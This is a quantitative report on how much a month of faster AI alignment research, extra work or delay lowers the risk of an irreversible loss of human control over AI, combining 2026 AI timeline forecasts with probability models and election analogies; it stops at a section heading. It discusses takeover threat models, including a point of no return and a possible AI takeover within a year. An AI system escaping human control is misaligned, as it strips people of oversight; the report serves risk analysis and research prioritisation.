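# How much a month of faster alignment research reduces the risk of AI catastrophe: the numerical estimates

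## What is being estimated, and in what units

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some researchers expect AI to become capable, at some point, of permanently escaping human control, and they think people can keep control only if alignment research reaches a certain stage before then. In principle, one could put a number on how much the chance of catastrophe falls if a research result arrives a month earlier. People who fund alignment research, or who are deciding whether to make a career of it, have offered figures that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Much of that difference reflects real disagreement about AI, but some of it arises because "a month" and "a reduction in risk" each have several meanings.

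The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and this report uses the same definition. The deadline is the date at which AI becomes able to cause such a catastrophe if alignment is still unsolved. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the important date is the point of no return, which may come years before any AI visibly holds power. In one of his examples, it is already too late while a company still has its superhuman system sealed off from the world, because nobody knows how to align it and rivals will build their own before anyone can persuade them not to.

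The required work is the total amount of research needed before such an AI would be safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), treats problems of this kind as having an unknown threshold of resources, below which the problem is not solved at all and above which it is solved completely. He admits that this is a simplification, since resources differ in quality and researchers get lucky or unlucky. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, so every estimate of the required work is a judgement. The completion date is the day on which the research programme, at its expected pace, finishes the required work. The risk if late is the probability of catastrophe given that the deadline passes with the work unfinished. It can be well below 100 percent, because an AI that nobody knows how to align might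 still turn out harmless, or people might refrain from using it.

### The worlds in which a month matters

An example with invented numbers shows how to combine these quantities. Research begins in January 2027, and a forecaster thinks it equally likely to be complete in any of the next 200 months. The example assumes she knows that the deadline is the end of March 2033, the 75th month. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent if the work is late and, for simplicity, at zero if it is done in time. The work is late in 125 of the 200 cases, or 62.5 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent of 62.5 percent, or 25 percent.

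Now suppose the whole programme finishes a month sooner. If it would have finished in 2029, it was already in time, and if it would have finished in 2040, it is still almost seven years late. The outcome changes only if the work would have been complete in April 2033 and is now complete in March. The probability of that is 1 in 200, and finishing in time removes a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, so the overall risk falls by 0.2 percentage points, from 25 percent to 24.8.

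A month of faster alignment research reduces the risk of catastrophe only in worlds where the work would otherwise have missed the deadline by less than a month. Most research is different. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, observes that without a given contribution a solution usually comes later rather than never, and that a solution normally yields continuing benefits. A fusion reactor that arrives a month early gives a month of extra electricity whatever the date, but an alignment solution that arrives a month early reduces the risk of this catastrophe only if the deadline falls in that month. Forecasters who put a high value on a month are therefore those who think alignment will be solved close to the deadline, whether just before or just after. A forecaster who is sure that alignment is decades behind will put a very low value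 on a month, and so will one who is sure that it is nearly finished, although the first expects disaster and the second does not.

In practice nobody knows the deadline either, a complication that Cotton-Barratt addressed in a 2015 paper for the Future of Humanity Institute. When both dates are unknown, the value of faster research still depends on the probability that the research would otherwise finish just after the deadline.

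Replacing the sharp deadline with a gradual one makes little difference to the estimate, as long as the forecaster's uncertainty about the dates spans much more time than the gradual rise in risk. Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future may be lost over several years. Suppose that being late adds no risk on the first day and that the risk climbs evenly to 40 percent over two years. A month's acceleration then removes only a twenty-fourth of that 40 percent in any one case, but it does so in 24 cases instead of one, so the total is again 0.2 percentage points (our arithmetic).

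The zero is harder to defend, because a finished solution still has to be used. In a 2022 essay urging alignment researchers to put more effort into "buying time", Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez gave each of a set of proposed safety measures only about a 20 percent chance of being used if OpenAI or DeepMind built human-level AI within a few years. If finishing in time helped in only one case out of five, the month in the example would be worth 0.04 points instead of 0.2 (our arithmetic). Leaving out adoption therefore makes research look more valuable than it is. An estimator can include it by counting adoption as part of the required work, or by subtracting the risk that remains if the work is done in time from the risk if it is late.

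### Three things called "a month"

In the example, the whole research programme finished a month sooner, which we will call "a month earlier". This is the simplest of the three quantities and the hardest for any one person to bring about. A single result that arrives in March instead of April moves the completion date by a month only if everything else was waiting for it. If some other problem was going to take longer anyway, the early result may not move the completion date at all.

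A funder or a new researcher can more plausibly supply a month's extra work, meaning one more month of research output at today's rate. In a field of constant size, this brings completion forward by a month, but in a growing field it brings completion forward by much less. Suppose a programme produces one unit of research a month today, doubles its output every year, and would finish in five years, when it will be producing 32 units a month. If somebody adds one extra unit now, the programme has one unit fewer to do at the end, which saves a thirty-second of a month, or about 23 hours. In general, extra work worth one month at today's rate brings completion forward by one month multiplied by today's rate and divided by the rate at completion. Cotton-Barratt gives the same result in terms of money. If the field will be spending R dollars a year when the solution comes, one extra dollar today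 brings the solution forward by 1/R years.

| Completion comes after | Monthly output by then (today = 1) | One month's extra work today brings it forward by |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 1 | 1 month |
| 1 year | 2 | 15 days |
| 3 years | 8 | 3.8 days |
| 5 years | 32 | 23 hours |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 43 minutes |

(Our arithmetic, for output that doubles every year.)

The relevant rate of research is the one around the deadline, because only programmes that finish close to the deadline can be rescued. In the earlier example, the deadline is a little over six years away, so if output doubles every year, it will be about 76 times today's by then. Finishing a month earlier was worth 0.2 points, but an extra month of work at today's rate is worth only 0.0026 points (our arithmetic). Two people who agree on every probability in the example could therefore publish estimates that differ by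 a factor of 76, depending on which of these they measure.

The rule assumes that the extra work does not affect the rest of the field. Cotton-Barratt adopts this as a working assumption and says it could fail in either direction. Early work may draw in resources by showing others that a field is worthwhile, or later funders may see fewer good opportunities left and give less. In an extreme favourable case, a month's extra work trains people and builds tools so effectively that the field's whole growth curve moves a month ahead. Completion then comes a month earlier, and the division by 76 no longer applies. Most research presumably falls between this case and the rule's assumption, and anyone giving an estimate should state where they place it.

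The last of the three is a month's delay, in which the deadline comes one month later while research continues. In theory this has exactly the same effect as moving the research a month earlier, because either way the research is a month further along at the deadline. The effect looks far larger than that of a month's extra work, and this comparison is a good part of Larsen and colleagues' argument. A delay gives the extra time to every alignment researcher at once, and if it comes at the end, the field is at its largest. In the doubling example, a month's delay five years from now yields as much research as 32 months at today's rate.

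A month's delay may not be equivalent to finishing the research a month earlier, for two reasons. First, research may not continue at its usual pace during the delay. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge accumulates at half its usual speed during a pause if the company turns all its computing power over to paying customers, and at slightly more than twice its usual speed if the company moves the computing power from its halted capability research into safety. These speeds are assumptions, not measurements, but they show that a month's delay can produce anywhere from half a month's worth of research to about two months' worth. Second, waiting has its own dangers, because existing AI systems stay in use. Gan therefore values a month's pause as the protection gained from learning minus the risk incurred during the pause, and that risk can exceed the protection.

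How the delay comes about matters too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which safety research extends the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely while general AI research pushes the capability frontier outward. The paper argues that a race hurts on both counts. The frontier moves faster, and competition draws people and AI labour away from safety, so that less safety work has been done by the time any given capability arrives. If that is right, a month's delay which comes from less racing brings more than a month of research with it. (Whether research done near the end is also worth more hour for hour is a separate matter, which the definition of a month's delay leaves open.)

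### Percentage points, relative reductions and microdooms

A fall in risk from 25 percent to 24.8 percent is a fall of 0.2 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 0.8 percent, because 0.2 is 0.8 percent of 25. A claim that some effort "cuts the risk by 1 percent" may mean either kind of reduction, and the difference depends on the starting risk, on which estimates vary widely. Gan's scenario starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also cites the Samotsvety forecasters, who gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A relative reduction of 1 percent is 0.75 percentage points at the first starting risk, 0.25 at the second and between 0.05 and 0.1 at the survey medians (our arithmetic). Percentage points are the better common unit because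 they can be added up and compared across authors who disagree about the starting risk.

For very small effects, such as that of one career or one grant, some writers use microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million change, or 0.0001 percentage points, in the probability of an existential catastrophe, which permanently destroys humanity or its future prospects. In the running example, being a month earlier reduces the risk by 2,000 microdooms, and a month's extra work reduces it by about 26. The conversion is exact only if the loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, as most people who use the unit assume.

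Some models use a hazard instead of a probability. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. As Gan explains, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of catastrophe in that year is about 11 percent, because a catastrophe can happen only once. The gap between accumulated hazard and probability widens as the risk grows, and a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 1.39. The same reduction in hazard therefore lowers the probability by different amounts depending on the initial risk. Removing 0.1 from the accumulated hazard lowers a 75 percent risk by 2.6 percentage points and a 25 percent risk by 7.9 (our arithmetic), because at the higher risk much of the hazard removed applies to cases where a catastrophe would happen anyway.

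### Medians, widths and long tails

Forecasters usually summarise an uncertain date by its median, the date that the event is equally likely to fall before or after. Estimating how likely the work is to miss the deadline by less than a month requires the width of the forecast as well as its median. The standard deviation measures that width. If a forecast follows a bell curve, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the median. With a median of March 2033 and a standard deviation of 24 months, there is about a two-thirds chance that the date falls between March 2031 and March 2035. A wider forecast has less probability in each month near the median and more in months far from it.

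The bell curve suits dates better than it suits the amount of work required, because a forecaster may be unsure whether the work will take hundreds of researcher-years or tens of thousands. Many models instead use a lognormal distribution for the work, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Its width is measured in natural-log units, so a width of 1 means that one standard deviation multiplies or divides the median by 2.72. With a median of 1,000 researcher-years and a width of 1, two thirds of the probability lies between about 370 and 2,700 researcher-years, and there is a 2 percent chance that the work takes more than 7,400. The long upper tail raises the average to about 1,650.

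For forecasters who know still less, and can't give even the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty, Cotton-Barratt proposes a log-uniform distribution as a rough approximation. It gives every doubling of the required work the same probability between a lower and an upper bound. If the total work required is between the amount done so far and 1,024 times that amount, there are ten doublings, and each has a 10 percent chance of bringing the solution. The first doubling takes as much work as the field has already done, and the last takes 512 times as much. The forecaster has to choose both bounds, because without them the probabilities would not add up to one.

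When a field's total output grows at a constant percentage rate, each doubling takes the same time, so a log-uniform distribution of the required work implies an even spread of completion dates. The forecaster in the March and April example used such a spread. If output doubles every year, her 200 months contain almost 17 doublings, so she allows for alignment needing about 100,000 times as much research as the field has done so far (our arithmetic).

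## The calculation with two uncertain dates

In the March and April example, the forecaster knew the deadline and was unsure only about the research. Real forecasters are unsure about both dates, but they can reduce the problem to one uncertain quantity, the gap D = A − C, where A is the date researchers finish the required work and C is the deadline, each counted in months from today. A gap of 10 means that researchers finish ten months too late, and a negative gap means that they finish early.

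### From two dates to one curve

In the simplest model, a catastrophe happens only if the work is late, and then with probability q, the risk if late. So

Risk = q × P(A > C) = q × P(D > 0)

Now let the whole research programme finish one month earlier while the deadline stays where it was. Every possible gap shrinks by a month, so the work is still late only if the original gap was more than a month. The risk becomes q × P(D > 1), and it has fallen by

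q × P(D > 0) − q × P(D > 1) = q × P(0 < D ≤ 1)

This is the chance of missing the deadline by a month or less, multiplied by q. A forecast of the gap is a curve whose height, the probability density, gives the probability per month. The chance that D lies between zero and one month is the area under the curve over that month. If the curve hardly rises or falls within a month, the area is simply the height at zero times one month. Writing f_D(0) for that height,

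Per-month risk reduction ≈ q × f_D(0)

Suppose next that the two dates are independent, meaning that learning one would tell the forecaster nothing about the other. Take any month t. The deadline falls in it with probability f_C(t), and the research finishes within a month after that with probability of about f_A(t). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible deadlines gives

f_D(0) = ∫ f_A(t) · f_C(t) dt

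The integral measures how much the two forecasts overlap, so it is large when both curves are high at the same dates. Reliability engineers use a closely related integral to find the probability that a component's strength exceeds the stress on it. *A Novel Three-Parameter Extended Weibull Distribution for Health Data Modelling* (2026) sets out the method, which multiplies the density of the strength by the cumulative probability of the stress and integrates the product. With A as the strength and C as the stress, this gives P(A > C), and its rate of change as A moves earlier is the overlap integral above. The paper's integral has no closed form unless the two curves share certain parameters, and the same is true of most pairs of date forecasts, including those that rest on a lognormal amount of work. When there is no closed form, a computer has to evaluate the integral numerically.

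The March and April forecaster can do this calculation by hand. She gave each of 200 months the same chance of being the completion date, so f_A(t) is 1/200 throughout and comes outside the integral, leaving only the probability that the deadline falls in those 200 months. If she is sure that it does, a month of faster research reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points at her q of 40 percent, the same as when she knew the deadline. If she gives a 30 percent chance to the deadline coming later or never, the reduction is 0.14 percentage points. We did the arithmetic for this and the other invented examples below.

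*The benefit of intervening sooner* (tsvibt, 2022), a blog post, derives the same integral for any plan that would keep AI from destroying the world. The integral's short form is f × n, where n is the number of years saved and f is the yearly probability of ruin around the time the plan would be complete. The post assumes that the dates are independent and that ruin is certain without the plan, which amounts to setting q at 1. In its main example, the plan is to raise human intelligence and let the people who benefit solve alignment. They have no chance of success for 20 years and then need ten successive stages of research averaging two years each, while AI has a 5 percent chance of causing ruin in any given year. Starting the plan in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and starting in 10 instead of 15 lowers it by 1.8.

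Spread over 60 months, those reductions are 0.038 and 0.030 points a month (our arithmetic). They are small because the plan takes 40 years on average, and with a 5 percent chance of ruin each year, the world has about a 10 percent chance of lasting 45 years. The plan helps more if the threat is slower. With a 3 percent chance of ruin each year, starting in 10 years instead of 15 reduces the risk by 3.1 points. tsvibt notes that the figures should be scaled down to account for the chance that the plan never works and the chance that ruin never comes.

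### Bell curves

If the two dates follow bell curves (strictly, a joint bell curve), the gap follows one too. Its mean, μ, is the mean completion date minus the mean deadline. Its width, σ, depends on the widths of the two forecasts and on the correlation ρ between them, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when the two dates tend to be early together or late together:

σ² = σ_A² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Aσ_C

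The height of the gap's curve at zero is then

f_D(0) = exp(−μ² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

When the mean gap is zero, the exponential equals 1 and the height is 0.399/σ. Suppose the completion date has a width of 96 months, the deadline has a width of 72 months, and the two are uncorrelated. Then σ = √(96² + 72²) = 120 months. Finishing a month earlier lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points if q = 1, or by 0.13 percentage points if q is 40 percent.

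Political scientists have long used this formula for elections. A single vote is decisive if the other votes are tied, and the chance of a tie is the density of the forecast vote share at 50 percent, divided by the number of voters. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, forecast the Democratic share of the national vote in the 1992 US presidential election at 51.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. About 92 million people were expected to vote, so if the popular vote had decided the election, the chance of an exact tie would have been about 1 in 13.3 million. They could estimate this even though no such tie had ever happened, because the figure comes from the forecast.

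The election forecasters recommend this route partly because people are very bad at judging probabilities close to zero directly. In alignment too, someone asked directly how much a month reduces the risk will probably give a worse estimate than someone asked for the two dates and how uncertain each one is. The forecasters had a great advantage, though, because they could estimate their uncertainty from the elections of 1948 to 1988, whereas nobody has a record of past alignment races from which to estimate σ.

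The probability of losing the race also isn't enough to calculate the value of a month. For a bell curve, that probability depends only on the ratio μ/σ, but the value of a month also depends on σ in months. *Safety timelines* (2022), by the research group Apart Research, gives such a probability. Fourteen people at a meeting in London drew their forecasts for advanced AI, and the few who also gave a date for solving alignment chose 2037. Apart turned that date into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years and compared it with the forecast for "weak" general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Alignment came first in 58.73 percent of the simulated cases, which leaves a 41 percent chance of being late. If the gap follows a bell curve, a month is then worth 1.6 percentage points when σ is 24 months and 0.16 when σ is 240 (our arithmetic, with q = 1).

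If the two dates are independent, however, the overlap integral has an upper limit. It is an average of one curve's height, weighted by the other curve, so it can't exceed the peak of either. A bell curve with a width of 120 months peaks at 0.33 percent a month, so on Apart's assumptions a month was worth at most 0.33 percentage points, whatever the shape of the Metaculus forecast. Apart also took 28.73 percent as the chance of doom from unaligned AI, the mean of 24 published estimates, and gave a solution a 90 percent chance of leading to a good outcome. Multiplying by both probabilities lowers the limit to 0.09 points (our arithmetic).

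### Correlation

A reader of *Safety timelines* objected that the two dates are very unlikely to be independent, and the reply conceded that the calculation was only an illustration. Correlation matters because a forecaster may know much more about the gap between the dates than about either date, for instance if the same AI tools will speed up both kinds of research.

In the example with widths of 96 and 72 months, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 subtracts 6,912 from σ², which leaves 7,488. The width of the gap falls from 120 months to about 87, and at a mean gap of zero the value of a month rises from 0.33 to 0.46 points. If the dates were perfectly correlated, σ would be the difference between the two widths, 24 months, and a month would be worth 1.66 points. With independent dates, a month can be worth at most 0.42 points, the peak of the wider curve, so a forecaster who gives a higher value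 has to assume a positive correlation. A negative correlation increases the width of the gap, and at ρ = −0.5 a month is worth 0.27 points.

The same correlation can lower the value of a month if the two dates are expected to be far apart. With the completion date expected 15 years after the deadline, a month reduces the risk by 0.11 points at ρ = 0 and only 0.05 at ρ = 0.5. When the dates move together, quick research or a late deadline is less likely to make up the 15 years.

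### Why a narrower forecast can raise or lower the figure

Correlation between the two dates affects the result by changing the width of the gap's distribution. The table gives the per-month risk reduction, in percentage points, for three mean gaps and four widths, with q = 1.

| Width of the gap (σ) | Mean gap 0 | Mean gap 60 months | Mean gap 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.66 | 0.07 | 0.000006 |
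| 60 months | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 120 months | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 240 months | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

(Our arithmetic.)

If the two dates are expected to be close, zero lies at the middle of the curve. A narrower forecast makes the curve taller there, so reducing the width from 240 months to 24 makes a month ten times as valuable. If the research is expected to finish five years late, zero lies far from the middle. A width of 24 months then gives a 99.4 percent chance that the research is late, and very little chance that it is late by only a little.

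Halving the width σ doubles the factor 1/σ in the formula, but it also quadruples the exponent μ²/2σ². For a gap of 60 months, reducing the width from 120 to 60 raises the exponent from 0.125 to 0.5, which shrinks the exponential from 0.88 to 0.61. The doubling of 1/σ outweighs this, so the figure rises from 0.29 to 0.40. At a width of 30, the exponent is 2 and the exponential is only 0.14, so the figure falls to 0.18.

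Gelman and colleagues describe the same pattern in elections. Better information reduces the chance of a tie in most states but increases it in a state that is almost evenly divided. They compare a forecast of 51 percent, give or take 2 points, with one of 51 percent, give or take 10. A tie is about 4.4 times as likely under the sharper forecast. If both forecasts were centred on 60 percent, a tie would be more than 30,000 times less likely under the sharper one. We calculated both factors ourselves.

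These figures do not depend on the sign of μ, so a month has the same value whether the gap is plus or minus 60 months.

### The highest figure a given gap allows

For a fixed mean gap other than zero, some width must give the highest value, since the figure falls towards zero both when σ is very small and when it is very large. To find that width, take the logarithm of the density:

ln f_D(0) = −ln σ − μ² / 2σ² − ½ ln(2π)

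Its derivative with respect to σ is −1/σ + μ²/σ³. This is positive when σ is smaller than |μ|, the size of the gap regardless of sign, and negative when σ is larger. The density therefore rises until σ = |μ| and falls from there on. Putting σ = |μ| back into the formula gives the ceiling:

Highest f_D(0) = exp(−½) / (|μ|√(2π)) = 0.242 / |μ|

With a mean gap of 60 months, a bell curve gives a forecaster at most 0.40 percentage points a month, whatever its width. The maximum falls to 0.20 points for a ten-year gap and 0.10 for a twenty-year gap. She then multiplies by her q, so a q of 40 percent and a ten-year gap give at most 0.08 points. At the maximum, the chance of being late is 84 percent if the research is behind on average and 16 percent if it is ahead.

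The result gives a quick check on any published estimate. Suppose someone estimates that a month of faster research reduces the risk by 1 percentage point. Even with q = 1, the mean gap can't be more than 24 months in either direction. The standard deviation σ can't be more than 40 months, because a bell curve with a larger σ never reaches a height of 1 percent per month. Anyone who gives that estimate is therefore implicitly claiming to know the gap between the two dates to within a few years.

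Some other shapes have a higher maximum. If the curve is symmetrical and has a single peak at μ, it is at least as high everywhere between zero and μ as it is at zero. The area between zero and μ is therefore at least |μ| times f_D(0). That area can't exceed 0.5, because half of the total probability lies on each side of the peak, so f_D(0) is at most 0.5/|μ|. For a gap of 60 months this is 0.83 percentage points, about twice the maximum for a bell curve.

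Toby Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023) uses a similar argument to derive a lower bound on the chance of a decisive vote. Its only substantive assumption about the forecast is that it has a single peak. At least one side of the 50 percent mark doesn't contain the peak. On that side the curve never falls as it approaches the mark, so its height at the mark is at least its average height over that side. The chance of a tie is then at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. Andrew Gelman's blog post about the result, *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), points out that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million, which is roughly one divided by the number of voters. Ord's lower bound is consistent with this, because it falls as the underdog's chance of winning falls.

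To apply the floor to the gap, the forecaster also has to say how large the gap could be, because research can be late by any number of years, whereas a vote share has to be between 0 and 100 percent. Suppose she gives both winning and losing the race at least a 30 percent chance and is sure that the gap is less than 300 months either way. If the curve has a single peak, a month of faster research then reduces the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points times q. The March and April example exactly equals its floor because its curve is flat, which is the worst case that a single peak allows. In that example, 62.5 percent of the probability is spread over the 125 months in which research is late, which makes 0.5 percent a month, or 0.2 points after multiplying by 40 percent.

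The lower bound no longer holds if the forecast has two peaks. A forecaster could put half of the probability on alignment being solved well in time and half on it coming far too late, with almost nothing in between. Ord finds such a shape very implausible before an election. It is more plausible for alignment, because someone might reasonably believe that either today's methods will nearly suffice or the problem needs decades of new science. She would give alignment about even odds of being solved in time, but a month of faster research would barely change those odds.

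### More than one month at a time

Multiplying the per-month figure by the number of months saved works when that number is small compared with σ. Gelman and colleagues do the equivalent for votes, calculating that a campaign that brings N extra supporters to the polls in one state has roughly N times a single voter's chance of deciding the election. N is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the result, which had a standard deviation of about 5 million votes in the 1992 forecast (our arithmetic). But an acceleration of 24 months may be as large as σ, so multiplying may be inaccurate.

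For an acceleration of k months, the exact reduction is q × P(0 < D ≤ k), where the probability is the area under the curve from zero to k. Multiplying the reduction per month by k approximates that area with a rectangle whose height is the curve's height at zero.

| Mean gap | Width (σ) | 24 × the per-month figure | Actual reduction from 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 months | 8.0 points | 7.9 points |
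| 0 | 24 months | 39.9 points | 34.1 points |
| 0 | 12 months | 79.8 points | 47.7 points |
| 60 months late | 24 months | 1.8 points | 6.1 points |
| 60 months early | 24 months | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |

(Our arithmetic, with q = 1.)

With a width of 120 months, the error is negligible. With a width of 12 months and an even race, multiplication gives a reduction of almost 80 percentage points, which is impossible because the initial risk was only 50 percent.

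If the research is 60 months behind and the width is 24 months, multiplying the value of one month by the number of months saved gives too low an estimate. Each month saved is worth more than the one before, at first by about 10 percent, so saving 24 months lowers the risk by over three times as much as multiplication gives. Saving 60 months would lower it by 49 percentage points, compared with 4.4 by multiplication. For a forecaster who expects the research to be 60 months ahead, each further month is worth less than the last. That forecaster's value for two years is about a tenth of the value for a forecaster who expects it to be 60 months behind, even though they agree on the value of a single month.

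The density's slope at zero, divided by its height there, is μ/σ² per month. At σ = 24 and μ = 60, this is about 10 percent a month, so even the figure for a single month is about 5 percent too low. At σ = 120 and the same μ, it is 0.4 percent a month, and a forecaster can safely multiply the one-month figure by a dozen or more to estimate the effect of that many months.

### When the width is itself uncertain

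Few forecasters could say with any confidence whether the right value of σ is 24 months or 240. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely and the mean gap zero should calculate the figure for each width and average the results. Half of 1.66 plus half of 0.17 is 0.91 points. This works because the overall chance of missing the deadline by less than a month is the average of the chances in the two scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Averaging the widths instead gives 132 months and a figure of 0.30 points, which is too low by a factor of three.

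Averaging the inputs can also give too high a figure. At a mean gap of 60 months, the two widths give results of 0.07 and 0.16, which average 0.12, but the average width of 132 months gives 0.27. Gelman and colleagues followed the correct procedure in their election model. They drew 1,250 sets of plausible parameters, calculated the chance of a tie for each, and averaged those chances.

Several people's views should likewise be combined by averaging the value each implies for a month, rather than averaging their gaps. Suppose two experts both use a width of 24 months, but one expects an even race and the other expects the research to finish ten years late. A month is worth 1.66 points on the first view and practically nothing on the second, so someone who trusts them equally should value it at 0.83 points. Averaging their gaps to 60 months instead gives 0.07, which is too low by a factor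 of eleven. The risk if late, q, should also be included in each scenario's value before averaging, because if it differs between scenarios, only its value in those where the race is close matters.

If the mean gap is itself uncertain and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ months, σ² in the formula becomes σ² + τ². A forecaster who expects a gap of 60 months, with a standard deviation of 24, gets 0.07 percentage points. If she also gives her estimate of the mean a standard deviation of 60 months, the total standard deviation becomes 65 months and the result rises to 0.40 points.

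Ord shows that leaving out this uncertainty can produce badly wrong estimates. Two theorists used the same model of an election, in which every voter chooses at random with the same fixed probability. John Banzhaf set that probability at exactly 50 percent and found that a vote's chance of being decisive was about one over the square root of the number of voters. Jason Brennan's estimate, for an electorate the size of America's in 2004, was about 1 in 10 to the power of 2,659, which is what the model gives if the probability is 50.5 percent. In a large electorate, the model's curve is so narrow that moving it by half a point reduces its height at the centre from very large to almost zero. Both estimates fit the evidence poorly. In 1985, a single vote decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had almost 2.5 million voters. According to Ord, allowing the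 peak to lie anywhere between 40 and 60 percent gives a chance of around one over the number of voters.

Very small values for a month of alignment research deserve the same suspicion. Gelman and colleagues trusted their finding that a decisive vote is much less likely in a landslide, but not the exact numbers, which depended on the far tails of their forecast. In the table of widths, a gap of 120 months with a width of 24 months gives 0.000006 points. If the forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that the true width is 240 months, a month is worth 0.015 points, more than 2,000 times as much.

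## The calculation with the forecasts of 2026

Forecasters have published many dates for advanced AI but hardly any for when alignment will be solved. The calculation therefore uses forecasts of advanced AI as a stand-in for the deadline, and the date when alignment is solved is mostly a matter of judgement. With the forecasts current in November 2026, most reasonable choices of dates imply that a month of faster research lowers the chance of missing the deadline by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. This figure must then be multiplied by q, the risk of catastrophe if alignment is solved late.

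### Three forecasts of advanced AI

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed of these forecasts and changed them several times during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives forecasts for the arrival of the "automated coder", defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

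In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved these dates slightly earlier and added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling their speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, as the group calculates from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, the date is November 2027 (both dates are our arithmetic).

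A report in early November moved the forecasts much further. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4 percent.

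All the forecasters in the group now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Their medians for this second milestone are therefore around the end of 2027, about 14 months from mid-November 2026.

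The group estimates the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, including some staff estimates of their own productivity, so the agreement between the results is weaker evidence than it looks. The group admits that such estimates may be too high, and that it published quickly and may have made modelling errors. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam is more sceptical, and argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI at work inside OpenAI and Google completes much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. He finds that the length of the real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had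 projected.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect a later date. In its list of questions on AGI in late July 2026, the median of about 1,900 forecasters for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, about 70 months away. They made those forecasts before METR's report, so the median may have moved since. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, reports a still later date in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, about 282 months away, if it arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability that it will arrive by then is 80 percent.

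### From the milestone to the deadline

None of these is a forecast of the deadline, and they concern different milestones. An automated coder needs only to write software. The Metaculus question requires a system that can, among other things, direct a robot to assemble a model car, and the institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could permanently escape human control before it can direct a robot to assemble a model car, or only years after the first automated coder.

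Zvi distinguishes the date when AI reaches a capability from the point of no return, and calls a point of no return in 2027 realistic but unlikely. He quotes Lifland, who is "very worried" that humanity might no longer be in control within 3 to 12 months. This is close to a forecast of the deadline, but it doesn't give a median date. Zvi also reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

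The forecasts of the AI Futures Project also leave out some ways the deadline could come later. Since August the group has forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group itself would like a slowdown, and Axios' *First look* describes its proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 through an international deal. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in notes to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the people who wrote the proposal give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. A forecast of the real deadline would have to include that chance.

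The calculation also needs a width for the distribution. Brendan Halstead, one of the August forecasters, gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. A lognormal distribution that fits both probabilities has a median of about 27 months from August 2026 and a width of about 1.5 natural-log units. His results from the group's model were roughly 70 and 90 percent for the same dates, which corresponds to a width of 1.2, but he thought those probabilities were too confident. We calculated the median and widths from his figures.

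A lognormal suits these forecasts better than a bell curve does. A bell curve with a median of 14 months and a standard deviation of two years would put more than a quarter of its probability in the past. AI Futures Project also described a lopsided distribution when a reader asked about its uncertainty. The uncertainty spreads over more years in the upper tail, where AI is further away.

### How hard researchers think alignment is

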